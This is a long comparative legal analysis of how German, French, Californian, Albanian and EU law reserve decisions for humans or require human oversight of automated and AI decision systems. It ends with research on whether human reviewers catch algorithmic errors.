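Germany's broadcasting fee is easy to automate because every household owes the same monthly amount. A provision reproduced in Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* lets regional broadcasters issue fee notices fully automatically where they have no discretion or margin of assessment. If the fee were €18 a month, a household that had paid nothing for three months would owe €54. An official would calculate the same amount, but might notice that the broadcaster had billed one flat twice.

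Suppose an authority "may" waive a fee where payment would cause undue hardship. A woman applies whose income is €20 above the limit for an automatic exemption because she works extra nights to pay for her son's care. An official could waive all of the fee, half of it or none. Software may not make any of these decisions alone, not even to grant the waiver, because section 35a makes no exception for decisions in the applicant's favour.

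The wording of the rule matters a great deal, as these invented provisions show.

| Provision | Discretion or margin of assessment? | Can software issue the decision alone? |
|---|---|---|
| The fee is €54 a quarter | Neither | Yes, if a legal provision permits it |
| The authority shall waive the fee for anyone on basic income support | Neither | Yes, if a legal provision permits it |
| The authority shall waive the fee in cases of undue hardship | Probably neither | Arguably yes, if a legal provision permits it |
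| The authority may waive the fee in cases of undue hardship | Discretion | No |

The third row is surprising because "undue hardship" is as difficult to judge there as in the fourth. But German courts normally decide for themselves what such an open term means, so the authority has no margin of assessment. The limit in section 35a therefore depends on how much freedom the statute gives the authority, which is a poor guide to how much judgement the case needs. A legislature that wanted to protect hardship applicants from automated refusals would have to decline to authorise automation for these decisions.

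Some German scholars think the section is too strict. A monograph from the publisher Duncker & Humblot argues that authorities may in principle automate decisions even where the law leaves them room to decide, and that automation becomes unlawful only when special circumstances of the individual case may need attention. An office could then let software handle routine waivers and send the rest to officials. This would save a lot of work, but the software would have to recognise unusual files, and an applicant's night shifts may be mentioned only in a letter because the form had no box for them. German law partly addresses this problem by requiring authorities that use automatic systems to consider relevant facts that a person reports and the automatic process would miss.

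Tax and social law already come close to the looser position. According to Guckelberger, both allow fully automated decisions unless an individual case gives reason for an official to handle it, and both let the administration decide whether to automate. A German claimant in a dispute like the Nevada unemployment appeals would probably fall under the social code, so section 35a would not protect them.

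Section 35a covers only acts issued entirely by machine, so it does not apply when an official confirms a machine's recommendation. The applicant would then have to rely on older law. German courts can annul a discretionary decision if the official never exercised the discretion, and the reasons in the notice should show what the official weighed. This works as a limit when the notice contains a stock sentence, but it is less useful when a language model has written two plausible paragraphs about the applicant's son, because a judge can't tell from them whether the official thought about him.

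The Bundestag can also loosen the rule with an ordinary statute. A later law could authorise automated discretion in a single programme without amending section 35a.

### France: officials must master the processing

French authorities may automate a decision that involves assessing someone's situation, but the software has to apply rules that officials set in advance and can explain. This requirement comes from a dispute over the 2018 statute that adapted French data protection law to the GDPR. The statute used the GDPR's exception for decisions authorised by national law to let authorities take individual decisions solely by algorithm. A group of senators asked the Constitutional Council, which can review statutes before they take effect, to strike the provision down.

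The senators argued that authorities would give up their power to assess individual cases. They also objected that, with self-learning software, even the authority would not know which rules had produced a decision. *Le coup de data permanent*, a French article on the law of algorithms, describes such software as improving during use without human intervention.

The Conseil constitutionnel upheld the provision on 12 June 2018 in *Décision n° 2018-765 DC*. It first reasoned that the statute let an authority assess people by algorithm only under rules and criteria that the body responsible for the processing had set in advance. Since those rules also had to comply with existing law, the Conseil found that the government was not giving up its power to make them.

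The Council relied on several protections. The notice must state that an algorithm produced the decision, and the person can ask for the algorithm's main features. The authority may not rely on an algorithm alone if a protected secret, such as one concerning national defence, prevents it from disclosing how the algorithm works. The person can appeal within the administration, which must decide again without relying exclusively on the algorithm. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, may not rest on an algorithm alone.

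Last, the Council ruled that an individual administrative decision cannot be based solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the control and validation of the body responsible for it. This is because the body must have mastery (*maîtrise*) of the processing and of how it changes, so that it can explain to the person, in detail and in an intelligible form, how the processing applied to them. *Contrôle des algorithmes et droit du contentieux administratif français*, an article on how French courts review algorithms, treats knowledge of the data and the processing as a question of democracy.

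The Council's requirement of "control and validation" rules out changes that nobody has approved, but an authority may still retrain its software every year if officials test and approve each new version.

Most commercial language models pass this part of the test because they do not learn from the cases they handle. A town that used one to allocate nursery places in March would be using the same parameters in June, unless the vendor had replaced the model. A hosted model that the vendor updates without warning is a problem because the town has not validated the change. An assistant that stores notes on earlier applications and consults them later is also a problem, because the notes may change how it treats the next family even if the model stays the same.

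The duty to explain is much harder to meet. If a parent asked why her daughter was refused a place, an official could show her the instructions and the file, but could not trace the refusal through the model's billions of numerical weights. The official could prompt the model for an explanation, but it would generate new text that might not describe how it had reached the result. He could also rerun the case with different working hours and report what changed, which is roughly the kind of explanation that the EU's Court of Justice suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. It is unclear whether that would be detailed enough for the French standard.

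The Council's first step is also hard for such a model to satisfy, because if the only instruction was to favour families in need, nobody at the town hall defined the criteria in advance. A fixed but unexplainable model therefore seems to fall outside what the Council approved, even though it is not the self-revising algorithm the Council named. The town could avoid the problem by using the model only to read the forms and then applying a published points system, with three points for a single parent and two for shift work. The parent could then check her score, and the remaining risk would be that the model had misread her form.

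The French conditions apply when an algorithm is the sole basis of the decision, so an official who confirms its recommendation may take the case outside them. The SCHUFA ruling makes it harder to avoid the conditions this way, because it interpreted the EU rule to which the French provision is an exception. But the Council has given weight to a human step required by law. In April 2020 it considered a university admissions statute that let only rejected applicants ask for the criteria used to examine their applications. It found that admissions were not fully automated, because a committee had to assess the merits of each application, and it required universities to publish their criteria after the admissions process. It did not examine how closely committees read the applications.

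The French rule is probably harder to relax than the German one. Parliament could rewrite the conditions, but 60 deputies or 60 senators could refer the new statute to the Constitutional Council.

### California: a clinician must refuse care

California has enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). In September 2024 it adopted a law on utilisation review, the process by which health insurers decide whether a treatment is medically necessary. The law's sponsor called it the Physicians Make Decisions Act, according to Law360's *A Look At Calif.'s New AI Law For Health Insurers*.

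Under the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or other licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may determine medical necessity, and they must review the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's history and the individual circumstances. If a surgeon requests 14 nights in a rehabilitation unit and the insurer's software predicts that 7 will be enough, the software may report its prediction, but it may not modify the request by cutting the stay to 7 nights or delay it by holding it in a queue.

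The law has looser rules for approvals. Health plan staff without a clinical licence may approve a request, and the explicit ban on software covers only denial, delay and modification. An insurer could therefore try to automate the easy approvals. But the next sentence of the statute reserves any "determination of medical necessity" for clinicians, and a regulator might read that as covering approvals too.

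SB 1120 also requires the software that advises the clinician to use the patient's own clinical information and not to base its determination solely on group data. The regulator can inspect the software, and the insurer must periodically review its results.

A doctor who signs a batch of denials without opening the files breaks this law, because it specifies what the doctor must review. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they denied through one system. But a doctor who reads the software's recommendation first, looks through the file for two minutes and agrees has probably complied, because SB 1120 sets no minimum time and does not require the doctor to reach a view before seeing the recommendation. The denial sent to the treating provider must include the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible,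 so the provider can dispute the decision with that person.

California's Department of Managed Health Care, which supervises most health plans in the state, can impose an administrative penalty for each failure to comply, after notice and a chance for a hearing. Its director must check and report on compliance as part of the periodic survey of each plan. A wilful violation by a health plan is a crime. The Insurance Commissioner can penalise the insurers that office supervises.

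### California: the "No Robo Bosses Act"

On 30 September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, a law on dismissals that is often described as a ban on firing by AI. It applies to private employers and most public ones from 1 July 2027. PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* lists it among 13 bills he signed that day, along with AB 1979, which bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement.

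Under the text of California's SB 947 (CalMatters, 2026), an employer may not rely "solely" on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer relies on the system "primarily", it must direct a human to corroborate the decision. The employer may not use the output if the reviewer cannot corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

SB 947 is a weaker kind of reservation than SB 1120.

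| | SB 1120 | SB 947 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | A licensed clinician competent in the issue | "A human" |
| What that person must use | The provider's recommendation, the medical history and the individual circumstances | The data behind the output, or other supporting information |
| Penalty | Administrative penalties for each failure; wilful violation by a health plan is a crime | $500 per violation, with other relief available in court |
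| Who enforces it | State health and insurance regulators | The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors |

The "or" in the second row allows a reviewer to corroborate a system's output with the same data that produced it. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026) gives the example of software that reads timecards and flags an employee for chronic absenteeism. A reviewer who opens the personnel file finds that the employee was on protected leave, so the employer cannot use the flag. If the reviewer checked only the timecards, however, he would find the same nine absences the software counted, and the statute would accept that as corroboration. Dismissing the employee would still be unlawful under leave law, but the human check would have missed the protected leave.

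Earlier drafts were stricter. The version covered by the California Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's June analysis, *SB 947* (2026), required the reviewer to carry out an independent investigation. Crowell's *California SB 947 No Robo Bosses Act*, a law firm's summary of a draft, also describes the corroboration as independent. The final text omits that requirement, along with a provision in earlier drafts that let workers sue for damages themselves.

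Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in October 2025, objecting that it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using harmless tools (Elletson, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, 2025). The vetoed bill also covered hiring, promotions and independent contractors (National Law Review, *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, 2026). SB 947 therefore does not cover an algorithm that rejects an applicant or cuts off a contract driver's account.

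SB 947 handles evidence better than most American rules on automated decisions. An employer that relied primarily on a system must give the worker a separate written notice saying that it did so and that a human corroborated the result. In enforcement proceedings, once the other side shows that the employer used a system, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This clause is untidily drafted. It refers to a system used for a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", and "deactivation" seems to be left over from drafts that covered gig workers. An employer could argue that the burden does not shift in dismissal cases, though the same sentence also mentions termination.

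The Act does not define "primarily". An employer can treat a score as one factor among several, much as the Wisconsin court treated the COMPAS score, and conclude that it need not give notice or seek corroboration, so the worker may never learn of the score.

A $500 penalty is also small. If a proper review takes a manager an hour and costs $60, an employer that looked only at the penalty would save money by skipping reviews unless it expected a penalty in more than 12% of cases (60 ÷ 500). Courts can add punitive damages and lawyers' fees, which makes skipping reviews riskier for a large employer. ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026) lists the enforcers as the labor commissioner, the state attorney general and local prosecutors, all of whom have other duties.

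A union can also waive SB 947's protection in a collective agreement, if the waiver is clear and the agreement covers pay and working conditions and protects workers from algorithmic management. This is defensible, since the union may negotiate something better than a $500 penalty.

### Federal attempts to override the state laws

By late November 2026 the federal government had tried several times to override state AI laws but had not enacted a statute that did so. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving part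 of a federal broadband fund.

Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a further attempt to override state laws. In July 2026 the FTC sought comments on a proposed statement that conflicting state laws are "impliedly preempted". The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no power to displace state law. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute either, but federal pressure can work without a court victory. Colorado faced lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI over its 2024 AI Act, and replaced the Act with a milder law in May 2026 before any judge had ruled.

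The FRONTIER Act, the leading bill in Congress, would stop states from imposing certain new duties on developers of very large models, but it would preserve state rules for deployers and users. California's SB 1120 binds insurers and SB 947 binds employers, so both should survive it. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, also proposed in November 2026 that state laws more protective than the bill should stand.

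ERISA, a 1974 federal law on employee benefits, prevents states from regulating health plans that employers fund themselves, so SB 1120 does not protect many Californians with insurance through work. SB 1120 also covers managed care under Medi-Cal, the state's Medicaid programme, only where any necessary federal approval exists and federal funding is not at risk. SB 947 exempts systems that employers reasonably need in order to comply with federal rules or contracts on aircraft development or defence.

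### Albania: a minister with no powers

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a cabinet that included an AI "minister" called Diella. According to the government's description in Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*, Diella began as a virtual assistant launched that January on e-Albania, the state's online services portal. By September about 36,000 documents carried its digital seal. Its new role was in public procurement, where Rama wanted to reduce corruption. Dnews' *Αλβανία* reports that the avatar promised in a video address to parliament to help people, not replace them, and that Gazment Bardhi, who led the opposition Democratic Party's group in parliament, threw the constitution at Rama.

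Two presidential decrees, of 12 and 15 September 2025, did less than the announcement. They appointed Rama and made him, as prime minister, responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister", but gave Diella itself no office or powers. Bardhi and 38 other members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to annul the parts about the "virtual minister", arguing that the president had created a ministry that the constitution does not provide for.

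The Court rejected the request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. According to 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026), the Court held that it could not review the decrees as legislation because they addressed one named official and made no general rules. It also held that the members of parliament lacked standing to bring a dispute over constitutional powers because they had not identified any power of their own that the decrees infringed. The Court therefore did not rule on the merits of their complaint, and ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* notes that it did not confirm that the appointment was constitutional.

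The rules on who may become a minister also did not help the challengers. *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes the Court's reasoning that the rules on eligibility and conflicting offices do not apply to the virtual minister because it is a computer program, not a natural person. This is logical but a little strange, since a foreign citizen presented as a minister could fail the eligibility test while a chatbot is exempt from it.

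The two dissenting judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, thought the Court should have decided the complaint. In their view, a minister has to be a natural person who carries political and legal responsibility, and presenting Diella as one was more than a question of image. A third judge agreed with the result but thought the Court should have stopped once it found that the decrees were not general rules, as Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) reports. He worried that the wider reasoning might prevent others from bringing these questions to the Court later.

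The majority's remarks about AI in government are the nearest thing Albania has to a general rule reserving public power for people. The Court wrote that a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a power that the constitution or a statute gives to an official. The official remains responsible for whatever the tool does. Radio Nacional reports that the Court also wanted a clear legal framework, human oversight and a way to suspend the system if someone might have manipulated its data.

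So the legal power to award a contract stays with the contracting authority, and Rama answers for Diella itself. But the Court did not specify how much work the official must do. Suppose four firms bid for a road contract, Diella ranks them, and a procurement officer signs the award to the top firm within a minute. The officer has formally made the decision. A losing bidder could argue that the tool had replaced the officer's power, which the Court ruled out, but would need evidence of what the officer did in that minute. The bidder would also have to persuade a judge to follow remarks from a case that the Court dismissed without deciding the complaint.

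## The EU AI Act's human-oversight rules

The Albanian court wanted human oversight of Diella and a way to suspend it. The EU already has a general law on both subjects, the AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689), which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Companies that develop certain AI systems must design them so that people can monitor, overrule and stop them, and the organisations that use these systems must appoint competent people to do so. The Act rarely requires a person to make the decision itself. Most of these duties had not begun to apply by late 2026, because the EU postponed them in July.

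### Risk categories and the military exclusion

The Act sorts AI systems by the risk their use poses. Article 5 bans a few uses. Police, for example, may not use AI to predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits, but they may use it to support a human assessment already based on facts linked to a crime. High-risk systems are legal but carry the strictest duties. Chatbots and some other systems must meet transparency rules so that people know they are dealing with a machine. Most other AI systems face few new obligations, and separate rules cover the large general-purpose models behind many products.

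A system must also count as AI under the Act's definition, which requires it to infer from its input how to produce its output. The preamble excludes software that only executes rules written by people. Michigan's MiDAS, which ran on if-then rules, would probably have fallen outside the Act.

Armies and intelligence services are largely outside the Act too. Article 2(3) excludes systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a law firm's marked-up copy). The exclusion depends on the system's purpose, regardless of who uses it, so it also covers a private contractor that analyses drone footage for an army. But if a border agency used the same software to screen asylum seekers, the Act would apply to that use. National security remains a matter for the member states,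 so a government that describes a system as a security tool has some influence over whether the Act applies to it.

### How a system becomes high-risk

The Act classifies AI systems as high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI that is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an independent safety assessment. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, which include ranking job applicants, assessing whether someone qualifies for essential public benefits, scoring a person's credit, estimating the risk that a suspect will reoffend, examining asylum and visa applications, and helping judges to research and apply the law. The list is exhaustive, though the Commission can add to it.

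Whether a system is high-risk depends on the purpose its provider gives it in instructions, advertising and technical documents. According to the European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a company cannot avoid the high-risk rules with a line in its terms of service if its sales material promotes a high-risk use. If it presents a general assistant as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's purpose. Outsourcing does not avoid the rules either, because the entries for public authorities also cover private firms that act on their behalf.

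Adding a person to the process does not affect whether Annex III covers a system. The European Commission reasons that human involvement cannot change what a system is for, and that oversight is a duty that follows from the classification. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* applies this to hiring, where a tool can be high-risk even if a recruiter formally decides, because its output heavily influences which candidates advance. At least until the SCHUFA ruling, an organisation could try to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by adding a human reviewer, but doing so helps very little under the AI Act.

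### The exemption for minor tasks

Article 6(3) exempts an Annex III system that poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the decision. The European Commission's *Article 6* page reproduces the provision, which lists four ways to qualify. The system may perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already completed, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing the human assessment, or only prepare for an assessment. The draft guidelines give examples of systems that qualify and systems that do not.

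| What the software does | Can it be exempt? |
|---|---|
| Sorts school applications by the grade applied for | Yes |
| Returns incomplete forms to applicants | Yes |
| Finds the legal provisions relevant to a benefit claim | Yes |
| Labels documents in a visa file "useful" or "less useful" | No |
| Recommends an outcome in a particular case | No |
| Compares past eligibility checks to find inconsistencies | Yes |
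| Compares past hiring decisions and evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics | No |

The system in the last row doesn't qualify for the exemption because it profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as reliability or performance at work. An Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, however small its task. The exemption therefore excludes most scoring and ranking of individuals, regardless of how much the score influences anyone.

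Software that summarises files is harder to classify. A search tool that retrieves every document with a given date changes nothing of substance, but a summary leaves things out, and an official who reads only the summary will decide without them. The Commission would refuse the exemption to visa software that filters out or hides documents, and the same reasoning should apply to a summary that omits a claimant's explanation. The Nevada appeals tool would not qualify for the exemption if it operated in the EU, because it recommends a specific outcome, which is more than preparation. A vendor could not avoid this by selling one module that extracts facts, another that assesses them and a third that drafts the letter, because the Commission would assess them as one system. It takes the same approach to AI agents that work together.

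The provider decides for itself whether it qualifies, which is a weakness. It must document its reasons before it sells the system, register the system in an EU database and show the assessment to national authorities if they ask. The July amendments kept the registration requirement but removed two items from the form, including a short summary of the provider's reasons. An outsider who searches the database can learn which condition a company relies on but may not learn its reasons.

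### Article 14, clause by clause

Article 14 binds the provider. Its first paragraph, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under the second paragraph, oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. If the instructions tell officials to read each file but a busy office approves the results unread, that is arguably foreseeable misuse, in which case a provider who designed only for attentive users has not done enough.

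Under Article 14(3), the provider can build safeguards into the system, identify safeguards for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the provider could design the screen to hide the software's recommendation until the official has recorded a view, or tell the deployer to limit each official to 20 files a day. The provider can set that limit with a sentence in the manual, but the deployer has to pay the staff needed to meet it. Safeguards must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, which implies that some high-risk systems will act with a good deal of independence.

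The fourth paragraph lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

People assigned to oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to understand its relevant capacities and limitations and to detect anomalies. They don't need to be able to explain how the model works inside. For example, an official who knows that the software often misreads handwritten letters has enough reason to check them, even without knowing why the errors occur.

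Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the only cognitive bias that the Act names. The wording is weak, since a warning on the login page might arguably satisfy it. The Act does not require anyone to measure whether overseers resist the bias, and experiments suggest that a warning alone would be poor evidence that they do. The deployer, which Article 14 does not bind, also controls several causes of the bias, such as a heavy caseload.

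The people overseeing the system must be able to interpret its output correctly. An official who sees "0.83" beside a claimant's name needs to know whether it is a probability of fraud or a ranking against other claimants. If it is a probability, about one in six claimants with that score have not committed fraud.

Human overseers must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, and to disregard, override or reverse its output. This gives them a power to intervene but no duty to use it. The word "reverse" suggests that they can intervene even after the output has taken effect.

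Last, the people overseeing the system must be able to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. A factory robot is safe when it stands still, but stopping software that approves weekly benefit payments could leave thousands of people without money. A safe halt there needs staff who can take over the claims, though Article 14 does not require the deployer to keep such staff.

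The fifth paragraph covers remote biometric identification, or recognising people at a distance, such as by matching faces in camera footage against a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. If a system produced 1,000 false matches and each checker wrongly confirmed one in ten, one checker would let through 100, while two who made their mistakes independently would let through 10. The same look-alike may fool both checkers, so the real figure would probably be between 10 and 100.

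The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. Authorities in these areas are the most likely to use the systems the rule covers.

### Oversight without a human decision

Except for the biometric check, Article 14 does not require a person to judge an individual case before the system acts. Article 26(11) requires deployers to inform people about Annex III systems that "make decisions or assist in making decisions" about them. The words "make decisions" would be unnecessary if the Act reserved these decisions for people.

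The Act is compatible with level 7 on the ten-level scale of automation, where the computer acts and then informs a person, provided that someone can monitor the system, reverse its results and stop it. Level 10, where the computer acts without regard to the person, would clearly fail. A regulator could object that one supervisor cannot "effectively" oversee 10,000 refusals a day, but the Act sets no ratio of supervisors to decisions, minimum review time or required rate of checks.

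The Act comes closest to reserving a decision for humans in its rules on police use of biometric identification after the event. Authorities may not take a decision with an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the system's output. The Act's preamble calls for humans to keep making the final decision in court, but a preamble guides interpretation and does not itself create rules.

### What the deployer must do

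The European Commission's *Article 26* page states that organisations using high-risk systems must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Support matters because a trained reviewer with the authority to overrule the software still needs time to read the file. But the Act also leaves organisations free to organise their own resources, and an agency under pressure would probably cite that clause to defend its staffing.

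Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Public authorities must register their use. They also may not use a system that the provider has failed to register, a rule that is easier to check than whether a human overseer is paying attention.

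The logs could show how many seconds passed between a recommendation and its approval, if the provider designed the system to record that. But the six-month minimum for keeping them is short. The Michigan claimants often discovered the fraud findings against them much later, when a deployer that kept logs for only six months would have had none left to show them.

The July amendments weakened the separate duty on AI literacy, which covers all systems. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff, but now they must take measures to support it and need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. Article 26 still requires trained overseers for high-risk systems.

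National market surveillance authorities enforce most of these duties. A company that breaches them can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller firms. Each member state decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies, so a benefits office may face no fine. People can complain to the authority, but the Act does not give them a general right to sue the deployer for poor oversight.

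### The rights assessment and the right to an explanation

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess the likely effect on fundamental rights before they first use an Annex III system. It covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt. The deployer must describe how and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected and how they could be harmed, how people will oversee the system, and what the deployer will do if things go wrong, including how people can complain.

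The deployer then reports the results of the assessment to the market surveillance authority, but does not need approval to proceed. The assessment's value depends on whether someone in the organisation takes the answers seriously. A benefits office that has to write down the number of reviewers and their caseload might notice that its plan allows two minutes per file. The July amendments let deployers refer to or reuse parts of a data protection assessment, and they instruct the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, to produce a questionnaire template. These changes save work but also make it easier to copy answers.

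Under Article 86, a person can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of a decision that a deployer based on the output of an Annex III system, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Critical infrastructure systems are exempt, and EU or national law can create other exceptions.

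The AI Act goes further than the GDPR by requiring the deployer to explain even a decision that a person made with the software's help. It does not give the person affected a right to a fresh decision, which they would have to seek through an ordinary appeal or under another law.

### A worked example: ranking jobseekers for a course

Suppose a public employment service has 40 places on a welding course and 200 applicants. It buys software that uses each applicant's record to estimate the chance that the course will lead to a job within six months, then ranks the applicants. The system is high-risk because Annex III covers AI that determines admission to vocational training. The exemption does not apply because the software predicts each person's prospects from personal data, which is profiling. The system would still be high-risk if an adviser signed the final list.

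The vendor has to build the means of oversight. The software might show advisers which facts raised or lowered each estimate, warn them that it is less reliable for people with long gaps in their record, and let them move an applicant up or down. The service has to choose and train the advisers, register its use of the system, assess the effect on applicants' rights, and tell all 200 applicants that it is using AI. If the service had built the software itself, it would have both sets of duties. It could also take on the provider's duties under Article 25 by buying an exempt document-sorting tool and changing its purpose to ranking people.

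The service could organise the checking in several ways.

| Arrangement | Work at 15 minutes a file | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| An adviser reads every file | 50 hours | Whatever the adviser overlooks |
| An adviser reads the files ranked 31 to 50 | 5 hours | Serious errors far from the cut-off |
| A supervisor watches the overall figures and can stop the system | None | Most errors about individuals |

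Reviewing only the applicants near the cutoff may miss the worst mistakes, although it looks efficient because a small correction there changes who gets a place. Suppose the software treats the two years a woman spent caring for her father as two years of failed job applications, and ranks her 160th when she should have been 12th. Nobody would open her file because she is too far from the cutoff.

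The AI Act does not clearly require the first arrangement. An inspector could argue that the third is not effective oversight, and the service could reply that its safeguards are proportionate to the risk of losing a place on a course. The GDPR is stricter if losing the place significantly affects the applicants, because the third arrangement leaves every decision to software and would need one of the exceptions in Article 22. The second might also need one for the 180 people whose files no one reads. The woman ranked 160th would probably discover the error if she asked for an explanation under Article 86, which should show that the gap in her record counted against her.

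### The law in late 2026

The high-risk rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the AI Act's Chapter III. Those sections contain the classification rules and the duties in Articles 14, 26 and 27.

| System | When the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| Annex III system first marketed from 2 December 2027 | Immediately |
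| AI in regulated products, first marketed from 2 August 2028 | Immediately |
| Older system | Only after a significant change in its design |
| Older system intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest, or earlier after such a change |

Whether an older system is exempt depends on when the first unit of its type and model reached the EU market. A vendor could sell one copy of its hiring software in November 2027 and go on selling the same version to private employers for years without complying. If it replaced the underlying model with a better one, it might lose the exemption. The rule gives vendors a reason to launch before the deadline and then leave an ageing product unchanged. Public authorities have a final deadline of August 2030, which the amending act did not move. The employment service would have to comply by then even if it bought the ranking software in early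 2027 and never changed it.

Article 86, which gives a right to an explanation, is in a different chapter that the act did not postpone, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only decisions based on high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and the provision that makes them high-risk does not apply until December 2027. A deployer who refused an explanation before then would have a strong defence.

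Technical standards are also late. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards organisations to write standards for high-risk systems, including on human oversight. A provider that follows a standard the EU has formally adopted is presumed to comply with the part of the Act it covers. Standards could define "effectively overseen" in terms an engineer can test, such as whether trial users notice errors planted in the output. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has meanwhile written its own guide to Article 14.

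The Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were due by 2 February 2026, but the draft appeared only in May. According to Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. Separate guidelines on the requirements are still to come. The July act also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on the deployer's duties in Article 26, but sets no date for them.

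### Was the postponement justified?

The EU justified delaying the rules by pointing to missing standards and the slow creation of national authorities, which it said would make compliance much more expensive and the start of the rules ineffective. This is a serious argument in the case of Article 14, because a provider that redesigned its software in 2026 might have had to redesign it again once standards clarified what regulators expected. The provider would also have risked large fines for failing to meet standards that did not yet exist, and authorities in different countries might have interpreted the same vague wording differently. Smaller companies, unlike large ones, often could not afford the lawyers needed to manage these risks.

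People whose applications and claims these systems assess must wait another 16 months for the protections, and longer if the system was already on the market. Companies that prepared for the original date have spent money that their slower competitors saved. The EU had known the deadline since 2024, and changing it in the last week makes the next one less credible. Under the amending act, the Commission should have its support measures ready in time to avoid further delays.

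The main weakness of the postponement is its breadth. A vendor may need a standard to know whether its screen presents a probability well enough, but an employment service doesn't need one to tell applicants that software ranked them, or to give its advisers the authority to change the ranking. Defenders can answer that deployers depend on the provider's instructions and on a settled list of high-risk systems, and that starting some duties early would cause confusion. That answer is reasonable for systems that may or may not fall under Annex III. It is much less convincing for software that ranks people for a training course, where informing them would take one more sentence in a letter.

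## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch a system's errors

Most of the laws described so far rely on a person to check the machine. That person may be a German official, a Californian doctor or an adviser with a ranked list of jobseekers. Researchers have tested people in this role for decades and found that they accept many of a system's mistakes and also reject good advice, so adding a reviewer can produce worse decisions than the software would make alone. Reviewers do help in some settings, mostly where they have information that the software lacks.

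### Green's review of 41 policies

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machine, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. Green compared these policies with research on how people use automated advice, and concluded that people could not reliably perform the role that any of the three types of policy gave them.

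Much of the research on human reviewers concerns automation bias, which leads people to fail to act because the system gave no alert, or to follow its advice when other evidence contradicts it. London police who supervised live facial recognition, for example, believed its matches were correct about three times as often as they were. Training reduced automation bias but did not remove it, and explanations of the system's output often made people trust wrong advice more.

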